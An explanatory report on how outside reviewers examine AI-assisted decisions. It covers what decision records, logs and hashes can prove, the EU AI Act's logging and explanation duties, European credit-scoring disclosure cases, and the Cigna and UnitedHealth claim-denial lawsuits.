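# Independent review of AI-assisted institutional decisions: what a reviewer must be able to inspect and what a decision record can prove

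## What a decision record is and who reviews it

In an independent review, a person or body outside an institution examines one of its AI-assisted decisions after the event. The reviewer may be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a hired expert or an adviser to the person affected. Banks, insurers, online platforms, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to score people, recommend outcomes and sometimes act without human approval. Nearly all the reviewer's evidence comes from the institution under review, the *audited party*, which usually chose what to keep.

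This section uses an invented case to explain its definitions. A woman applies to a public agency for housing benefit. The agency's model uses her application and some tax data to estimate how likely it is that her household earns more than the scheme allows, and gives her a score of 82 out of 100. Under the agency's rule, claims that score 70 or more go to an official, who must read the payslips and may refuse the claim only if they show more than €1,900 a month. An official signs a refusal. The agency informs the claimant by letter that she does not meet the income condition, and she thinks this is wrong.

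### What is in the file

The agency might hold the input data, the model's version number, the score, the text of the rule, the official's note, an event log and a copy of the letter. People tend to call all of these together "the record", which causes problems because the items serve different purposes.

A *log* is an automatic, time-ordered list of events in a system. The agency's log might record the score at 09:14, the official opening the file at 14:07:31 and the signature at 14:08:10. It would show that the official signed 39 seconds after opening the file, which is not long for reading payslips, but it need not contain any reason for the refusal. Documentation of the system, such as the supplier's description and the test results, applies to all claimants and does not mention individual cases. A *decision record* is the account of one decision: what the agency decided, who decided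 it, on what material, under which rule and with what limits.

In this file, the nearest thing to a decision record is the official's note, which may be one line long. Brandes (2026), an independent researcher, says in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often the step between them. If that is right, this file is typical. Without that step, later readers infer more from the outcome than it supports. A second agency, for example, might read "refused on income" as "concealed income". Brandes proposes ten questions that a record should answer, including what the decision does *not* establish.

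The note also contains the *stated reasons*, the explanation a person or a model wrote for the decision, which may differ from what caused it. Their date matters. American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and Brandes cites a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. If the official left the note blank and the agency's lawyers write a full account eight months later, that account may be correct, but a reader has no way to tell it from a rationalisation.

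### Four ways to fail

Brandes separates four properties that people easily run together, and the benefit refusal could fail on any of them.

*Conformance* means that the record has the required form and fields, which software can check. If the agency's template requires a model version and the record has no such field, the check fails, and anyone can see why without knowing about housing benefit.

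A decision record can have an entry in every field and still lack *adequacy*, which means having answers specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, bound it (know how far anyone may rely on it), re-derive it and challenge it. Suppose the entry under "reason" is "Conditions not met following assessment". The software accepts this entry, but the claimant's adviser can't use it without knowing which condition was not met and on what evidence. Judging adequacy requires a reader, because a check that the field is filled would accept either a stock phrase or a real answer.

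Now suppose the official writes a specific note: "Payslips for March to May read; average income €2,140." In fact, the official never opened the payslips and copied the figure from the model's estimate. This is a failure of *fidelity*, meaning that what the record states about the decision is untrue. The reviewer cannot detect this from the note alone, because a true note could have exactly the same wording. The reviewer needs outside evidence, such as the payslips or an access log kept by a separate company that stores the agency's documents. That access log would be an *independent record*, a record of the same events written by someone the audited party does not control.

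*Merits* concern whether the decision itself was right. If the official truthfully writes that the payslips average €1,840 and that she refused the claim because the score was 82, anyone can compare that average with the agency's €1,900 limit and see that the refusal breaks the agency's own rule. Brandes counts such a record as "sufficient", meaning adequate and true, even though the decision was wrong. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

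To test how much automatic checks can catch, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 variants with one defect each. Basic validation of the format rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required property. It accepted the other 113, which had an emptied answer, a missing specialist field or two parts that contradicted each other. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were empty. Basic validation and three stricter checks together caught all 164 defects. However, the same four checks passed a record in which Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement, and a truthful record of a misapplied rule. Brandes wrote the format, the records, the defects and the stricter checks, so the figure of 51 in 164 does not estimate how checks perform on real files. But the one blank record is enough to show that a record can pass basic validation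 without answering any of the questions.

### Two senses of completeness

*Completeness* means that nothing that should be in the record is missing. A whole decision may be missing from a set, or something may be missing from the record of a single decision. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the model overestimates the incomes of self-employed people and asks for every refusal since January. The agency hands over 412, and the reviewer needs to know whether that is all of them. Within one of those cases, the claimant may have sent a letter from her employer explaining a one-off bonus. If the post room never scanned it, her file lacks the most important evidence.

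Checking that the set of records is complete takes different evidence from checking a single file. Serial numbers help with the set, since a reviewer can see a jump from 208 to 210, but they don't reveal a case that the agency never numbered. A list of the letters that a postal contractor delivered would be better. For a single file, the obvious witness is the claimant, who knows what she sent. The agency's own papers cannot prove that either the set or the file is complete. Brandes relies here on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

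### Hashes, hash chains and signatures

*Integrity* is a narrower property: nobody has changed the record since somebody wrote it. Cryptography is good at this.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one digit of an income figure gives a completely different hash, and if the formula is sound, there is no practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. So if the claimant's adviser notes the hash of the decision record on the day of the refusal, she can recompute it a year later to check whether the file has changed.

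A *hash chain* extends this to a whole log. The system computes the hash of each entry from the entry together with the previous hash:

hash(n) = H( entry(n), hash(n − 1) )

If somebody edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored with entry 41, and the mismatch continues to the end of the log. But whoever controls the entire log can edit entry 40 and then recompute everything after it, so the chain constrains the agency only if someone outside the agency holds a recent hash. A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. The signature doesn't show whether the holder was the official herself or a colleague using her login.

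The protection is worth having. Brandes reports a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some respondents described coworkers falsifying records. In one account, somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A hash held by an outsider would have exposed the changes.

A hash chain would not have exposed the official who typed "payslips read" without reading them, because it detects changes to an entry whether or not the entry was true. If the post room never scanned the employer's letter, the chain has no entry for it and shows no break. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain, so the deletion can be detected only if someone elsewhere holds a hash from one of the deleted entries.

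An unaltered and truthful log can still lack the fact that a reviewer needs. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) discusses four legal questions that a reviewer cannot answer from a bare log of actions, times and permissions. Whether a human was able to intervene depends on who had authority to override the system and how long they had to do it. Whether delegated authority was valid when somebody used it depends on what authority someone had granted and whether they had revoked it. The other two questions are whether protected data left a controlled environment and whether an information barrier held. In Janssen's example of a barrier, one software agent reads confidential deal documents, another sends messages to a trading desk, and the log lists both acts as permitted. The log does not show whether information passed from the documents into the messages, which would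 be the breach.

Janssen concludes that a reviewer can answer such questions from a record only if it both assigns events to the relevant legal category and states how they are related. In the benefit case, a reviewer cannot tell from "user 5521 approved" whether that user had the power to overrule the score. This conclusion is almost true by construction, since Janssen picks questions whose answers a bare log leaves out. Whether real logs are that bare has to be tested, and the report describes a planned experiment with three expert panels but gives no results.

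### Reviewing the whole process

Suppose the official did read the payslips and apply the rule, but the model flags irregular incomes as high ones and so sends far too many self-employed people to a hurried check. One claimant's decision record will not reveal that problem. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) set out a framework, which they call reviewability, for keeping records of the entire process. They took the idea from English administrative law, where courts generally examine how the decision-maker reached an outcome rather than whether it was right. For example, courts ask whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether she handed the decision over entirely to someone else. A reviewer can often ask such questions about an automated process without understanding the inside of the model, provided that somebody kept the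 right material at each stage.

| Stage | Steps | What a reviewer might look for in the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the agency wanted a score; what risks it foresaw; whether the supplier must submit to audits |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which households the training data covered; what stood in for "income"; error rates for the self-employed |
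| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the official saw on screen and did; the letter; what happened to the claimant next |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Earlier audits and the agency's response; what it released, and to whom |

For the "use" step, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice departs from written procedure. The agency's manual may require officials to read payslips, but that is not evidence that this official read the payslips in this case.

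They oppose recording everything, because indiscriminate recording is expensive, threatens privacy, and can overwhelm a reviewer. Their test is that information should be relevant to the particular relationship of accountability, accurate (they add "correct, complete, and representative"), proportionate to the transparency the situation requires, and comprehensible to whoever receives it. The full training data would fail on proportion and comprehensibility if the agency sent it to the claimant's adviser, but might meet all four criteria if the agency sent it to a regulator's statistician. "Accurate" covers both fidelity and completeness, and so gives the agency a standard to meet without giving the reviewer a way to check whether the agency met it.

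The framework leaves the format of records open and expects reviewers to gather material from several stages. Brandes wants the decision to be understandable from one record made at the time. The claimant probably needs that single record first, because it is what she can challenge. If the model is the problem, someone will also have to examine the records of how the supplier built it.

### Who reviews, and what they can demand

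A court can order the parties to produce documents and question witnesses. But somebody has to bring a case first, and the court may limit its review to the process and the reasons the agency gave at the time.

Regulators can start a review on their own initiative, but their powers vary a good deal, even within one statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation created under the Act where their mandate requires it. They must request it through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which can in turn request it from the company or agency. The AI Office, the European Commission's own supervisor, has stronger powers over the operators within its remit. It can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of their average daily income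 or turnover to compel correct and complete answers in an inspection.

An auditor can inspect only what the law or the engagement contract allows, and a supplier bound by neither may hold the material. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. They therefore advise writing audit rights into the purchase contract.

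Canada's federal government regularly uses contracted experts to review automated decision systems. Departments rate each project's impact from 1 to 4, and those rated 2 or higher need a peer review. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department planning to use the system picks the reviewer, signs the agreement and assembles the documents, which should include the impact assessment, source code, audit trails and evidence of bias testing. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", and they assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Level 4 projects require at least two experts and two independent reports. The department publishes the report, or a plain-language summary with a justification, before the system goes into production.

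The guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest and tells departments to assess and mitigate any conflict. It gives the reviewer no power to compel anything, and a review before launch has no live decisions to examine. A Canadian peer reviewer might well have warned the agency about irregular incomes, but she could not have found out whether anybody read this claimant's payslips.

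The affected person's adviser has the weakest position: the letter, whatever the client kept, and whatever the law entitles the client to ask for.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts separate duties on the *provider*, who develops a system, and the *deployer*, who uses it (here, the agency). Its record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for benefits.

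Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't expressly require the log of a benefits model to identify the official who signed the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures caused by unclear roles, delegation and oversight that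 nobody exercised.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control. Under paragraph 6 of Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*), the agency, as deployer, must keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A reviewer who wants two years of refusals may therefore find that the agency has lawfully deleted most of them from the log.

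The claimant has no right to the logs under these articles, but she may be entitled to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand one from the deployer if the deployer based a decision on an Annex III system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. (Annex III's second category, critical infrastructure, is excepted.) The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. Article 86 requires them to be "clear and meaningful", and how much deployers must disclose to meet that standard will depend on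 how courts interpret it.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in another chapter and applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

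The claimant's right to an explanation looks doubtful in practice, although she already has it on paper. Article 86 depends on the system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) is another obstacle. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86 too, so an agency that has not changed its model since 2025 could have until 2030 to comply.

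Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc reads this as including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, so that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The official's signature could determine which law applies. The GDPR's stricter rules cover decisions made solely by automated means, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and the agency will point out that an official signed this one. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it applies whoever signed, as long as the agency based its decision on the system's output.

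## A refused phone contract: what a credit-scoring firm had to disclose

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the firm had reached its result. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) set out what a firm must explain under the GDPR.

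### An explanation that did not fit the refusal

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The firm went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to disclose more than it had already sent. The secrets it claimed included its calculation logic and exact data sources, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

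In October 2019 the court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The firm had given CK a score and told her it had calculated it by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at the score, and that the firm should at least have given a proper reason for withholding more.

The ruling became final, but CK received nothing new. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged the council before the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to say exactly what the firm must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

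- the personal data about CK that the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the firm had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for instance, if the firm treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike)

With these, a specialist could redo CK's calculation. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could verify the rest. The court doesn't explain in its judgment how the list would help, but the reason is presumably that a firm could far more easily invent a formula to fit one customer's score than one to fit a year of scores.

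The information that CK received, including her score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford €10 a month. The firm may have calculated two scores in different ways, or it may have described a method that it never used on her. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was "contrary to the facts". It asked the CJEU, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can use it to check whether the decision rested on what the firm told her.

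### When a score counts as a decision

The operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK the contract. This matters because the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) is tied to automated decisions under Article 22. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

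If only the operator makes a decision, the customer can be left without an explanation from anyone. Blasek (2025) outlines how this happens in Germany, where the bank gives no information about the score and the credit agency gives only general information because it says it makes no decision itself.

The CJEU had narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract, in the wording of PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. CK's case was on hold for about a year until that judgment. The Vienna court then did not withdraw its questions, because the judgment had not covered what the explanation must contain.

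### What the firm must explain

The CJEU started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h). Where the English text says "meaningful", the Dutch uses a word for useful and the Romanian one for relevant, and the Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish one to principles. The right therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a firm uses personal data to reach a particular result.

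Article 12 adds a requirement about form. The information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in plain language.

Article 22(3) lets people express their view on an automated decision and contest it. The CJEU found that they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A complicated calculation does not exempt the firm from this duty. Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

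If the firm had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could therefore obtain it under her ordinary right of access to her data. The firm also had to explain how it had produced that profile and why the result differed from the "equal weighting" score.

Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, and nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose that the firm estimates the probability that a customer will pay as

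p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of forty factors. CK could hold the whole formula and still have no idea that her last change of address had cost her the contract. The expert's list and the Court's explanation serve different purposes. A specialist who wants to redo the calculation needs the formula, while CK needs to know what counted against her so that she can argue about it.

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that it expected a high standard from then on. It said that a blanket description of scoring procedures would probably not suffice, that the explanation had to address the individual's own case, and that breaches could lead to fines. In a later decision on the credit agency KSV1870, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found a breach of Article 22(1) and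 ordered that full and intelligible information be provided within four weeks.

### Showing what different data would have changed

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough for the firm to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether that explanation would be sufficient.

Two months later a German court ordered the kind of disclosure that had been suggested. A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and they had all turned her down. She sued the credit agency Schufa, which had published only general explanations, such as that defaults and frequent moves lower a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth) found that these explanations did not show which of her data had affected her score, in which direction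 or how strongly. For each score on a list of those Schufa had sent out between December 2022 and October 2023, the court ordered it to disclose the score, the data used and, for every item of data, what the score would have been without that item.

If S(x) is the score from all her data, the effect of item *i* is

effect of *i* = S(x) − S(x without *i*)

In an invented example, everyone starts with 100 points. The agency subtracts 20 if there is any late payment on file, 5 for each recent move and 10 for a credit card less than a year old. An applicant with three late payments, two moves and a new card scores 60. Without the card she would score 70, so its effect is −10. Without one of the moves she would score 65. But if the agency leaves out any one late payment, the score stays at 60, because the other two still trigger the penalty. She would conclude that late payments did not matter,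 although they lowered her score more than anything else.

LG Bayreuth anticipated this problem. If removing any one of several similar items would not change the score, Schufa must group them and state what the score would be without the whole group. In the example, that score is 80, so the applicant can see that these items together lowered hers.

Leaving an item out is only one kind of variation. The applicant might prefer to know what would happen if her card were two years old instead of two months, but the Bayreuth order doesn't require Schufa to tell her. Still, she learns far more from these numbers than CK learned from "equal weighting". The court also awarded her €3,000 for her sense of powerlessness, even though it thought the banks might well have refused her even if Schufa had followed the rules.

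### The case for secrecy

Credit agencies have reason to keep their formulas secret, because a customer who obtained one through an access request could share it with a competitor. The German Federal Court of Justice accepted this argument in 2014. As Blasek summarises the ruling, the score formula, the weights and the make-up of the comparison groups were trade secrets that took precedence over transparency. An Austrian statute generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret.

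Another worry is that people could game the score. It predicts behaviour from signs such as frequent moves, and Schufa told the Bayreuth court that people who move often are frequently out of their creditors' reach or miss payments. Someone who knows this could hide a new address from her bank and improve her score without becoming any more likely to pay.

Disclosure can also expose other people. The Vienna expert's list of a year's scores would have given CK information about strangers.

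The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, but it did not let the firm decide how much. If a firm thinks the information it has to disclose contains either, it must give the allegedly protected material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see, but it may not withhold everything. Austria could not keep its general exclusion, because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

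LG Bayreuth responded to the argument about competitors by observing that a formula is useless to the person affected but may be very useful to someone who wants Schufa's secrets. Scores calculated with one item left out help the person without allowing an outsider to rebuild the system. The court added that Schufa's commercial position probably depends less on its software than on the many businesses that regularly send it data. This seems right for a single disclosure, but the court did not discuss whether a rival could collect thousands of them and work out a good deal more.

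The same court favoured disclosure partly because people could then avoid conduct that lowers their score. This answers the objection about gaming only when the change in conduct makes someone a better risk, as starting to pay bills on time does but hiding a move does not. A firm could reasonably ask the authority to consider withholding details that people can easily manipulate, but it would have to make that case for those particular details.

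### Two readers with different files

The person affected and the official reviewer may therefore see different things. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet gives an authority its weights and a sample of other customers' scores, and the authority decides that CK should receive only a page of explanation with some figures showing how her score would change if the inputs were different. CK can notice that the firm has an old address for her, which the authority has no way of knowing, but she can't tell whether the page misdescribes the weights, which the authority can check.

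The Vienna court asked what minimum information CK must receive if the version disclosed to her differs from the one the court sees. It proposed a list that included the input data, the influence of each parameter and an explanation of her rating. The CJEU did not adopt a minimum list. It cited an earlier case in which it had allowed a national court to disclose protected personal data to the opposing party, in full or in part, to the extent needed for an effective remedy. The EU's trade secrets directive sets a firmer rule for litigation over stolen secrets. When a court limits who can see documents, it must give access to at least one person from each party and their lawyers. The CJEU quoted this rule but did not say whether anything similar applies to access requests.

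A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* also notes practical problems: the judgment does not specify when and how firms should consult the authorities, and those authorities must do the work. The duty to submit material may also have a loophole. It covers the information that the firm owes the customer, and the firm does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm to her. The firm might therefore argue that this duty never requires it to give the authority the formula. The authority would then have to rely on its general power under Article 58 of the GDPR to demand whatever it needs for its tasks.

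### Proving that there was a decision

Many later cases have depended on whether the claimant can first show that a score decided anything. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, several German regional courts have been generous to claimants on this point, while the higher regional courts demand specific proof that the score determined the individual decision. Schufa has said it will appeal against the Bayreuth judgment.

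LG Bayreuth presumed that businesses which pay for Schufa's scores rely heavily on them, and left it to Schufa to show otherwise. Schufa replied that its contracts forbid customers to process the score automatically, but it offered no evidence of how customers actually made their decisions, although the court thought Schufa could simply have asked them.

In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), OLG Bamberg, a higher court, took the opposite view of who must find out whether a score led to a refusal. The claimant only vaguely suspected that a bad score had lost them a rented flat, and the court pointed out that another applicant might have offered more rent. It placed no burden on the agency, because the landlord's reasoning lay outside the agency's knowledge and responsibility. The court said it intended to dismiss the appeal, and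 added that Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle anyone to every processing step and algorithm. That reading is compatible with the CJEU's 2025 judgment, which the court did not cite, but it leaves out the explanation that a firm owes once there is an automated decision.

Differences in the facts explain part of the disagreement. A bank that handles small loans in bulk probably follows the score, while a private landlord may not. But in either case the claimant has to prove something about the reasoning of a third party that holds the records.

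Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has made this harder. A mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. It could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order. The agency objected that the man should not be entitled to an explanation merely because the score might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some point". In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court agreed and set aside the judgment because the lower court had made no finding that the company took a decision about him.

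So he may need the mail-order company's decision record before he can demand an explanation from the agency. If the company ever made that record, it would be seven years old. In December, *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reported another request for a CJEU ruling on automated credit scoring, which may clarify Article 22 further.

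### Whether the method described is the one that ran

The CJEU requires firms to explain what they "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches the GDPR. The court did not say that the person must be able to tell from the explanation that it is false. The Vienna court had asked about this, but the CJEU answered that question together with two others, and the joint answer covers only what the firm must explain and in what form. CK can use a different part of Article 15 to check whether personal data such as her address is correct, but not to find out what the firm did with it.

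CK at least had reason to be suspicious, because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. Suppose the firm had instead told her, in plain language, that she had failed because of a recent move, when the model had in fact lowered her score because of her age. The explanation would have been concise and intelligible, and nothing she had would have contradicted it.

Figures showing how a score would change with different inputs have the same weakness, since the firm calculates them itself. The Bayreuth judgment of April 2025 concerns scores from 2022 and 2023. To comply truthfully, Schufa needs the version of the model that produced each score and the woman's data as they stood at the time. By April 2026 it had completely revised its scoring criteria, according to Biallo's *Was bringt der neue Schufa-Score?* (2026). If an agency ran old data through a new model, it would get plausible figures,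 but they would describe a method that played no part in the refusals.

An authority or court could test the explanation properly by rerunning the stored model on CK's stored data and comparing the result with the score in the phone operator's files. The operator's copy is an independent record because Dun & Bradstreet doesn't control it. One match would prove little, since countless formulas give the same score for one person. If the formula also reproduced the year of scores on the expert's list, and the reviewer checked a sample of those against the copies other businesses had received, the firm would find it hard to pass off an invented method as the real one. The judgment doesn't require anyone to run this test, and CK could not tell from her letter whether anyone had.

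## Insurance denials signed by a doctor: what a sign-off proves

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient often gets a letter signed by a doctor, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Two lawsuits, against Cigna and UnitedHealth, depend on what those doctors did before the insurer refused to pay.

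### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In March 2023, the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

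Former employees said Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and sent mismatches to a medical director, who could sign the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

The reporters relied on internal documents and did not time the doctors. One document was a spreadsheet that listed medical directors by name, with the number of cases each had handled in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told them that the column counted denials. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The article does not explain how Cigna calculated that average.

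The counts allow a rough check that doesn't depend on it. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for forty eight-hour days, she would have had

(40 × 8 × 3,600 seconds) / 121,000 claims ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim

So even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, she cannot have read many patient files, unless the column counts something other than denials she was supposed to review.

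Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The Hospitalist also reported Cigna's position that the technology verifies coding on standard, low-cost procedures. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Former staff describe PxDx as a lookup list, which few people would call artificial intelligence. This makes little difference to the sign-off, because a doctor can approve the output of a list or a model equally easily without reading it.

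Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden's denial was wrong, but Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, maintains that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of those claims, even if no doctor read the files.

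### A promise that a medical director would decide

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using the software. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading of the plan. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling settles what the promise means but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

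Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because of an affidavit from a Cigna medical officer, who stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, and Drozd found no genuine dispute that their insurance claims had never gone through it. The lack of letters shows this only if a PxDx denial always produces one. To test that, the patients would have needed the software's own list of flagged claims, which Cigna also holds.

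The complaint of a fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, mentioned a 2016 denial letter that referred to PxDx. Drozd dismissed two of Rentsch's claims as too late, partly because that letter should have alerted him. A month later, Cigna denied having sent Rentsch the letter.

Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment. Three patients can still argue that Cigna broke its duty by letting PxDx decide. In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by lawyers for the two sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, will prove it wrong. The two sides proposed to finish discovery by May 2026 and to argue until December 2026 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court issued its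 own *Scheduling Order* (2025) in June of that year.

### UnitedHealth and the date of the next review

In the UnitedHealth case, the software operates further from the doctor's signature. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Some members need daily care in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, and UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether the plan should keep paying for it. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay and where they will go afterwards, based on the experience of similar patients.

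The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. They also say the company knew the model "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports.

UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but may not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The evidence for this account is two written declarations made on the company's behalf.

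However, UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. The tool could therefore affect a denial even if the doctor never saw its prediction. Suppose it predicts a stay of 14 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14. The doctor may make a real decision about the patient's condition that day, but without the tool, the question might not have come up until day 20. The company says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

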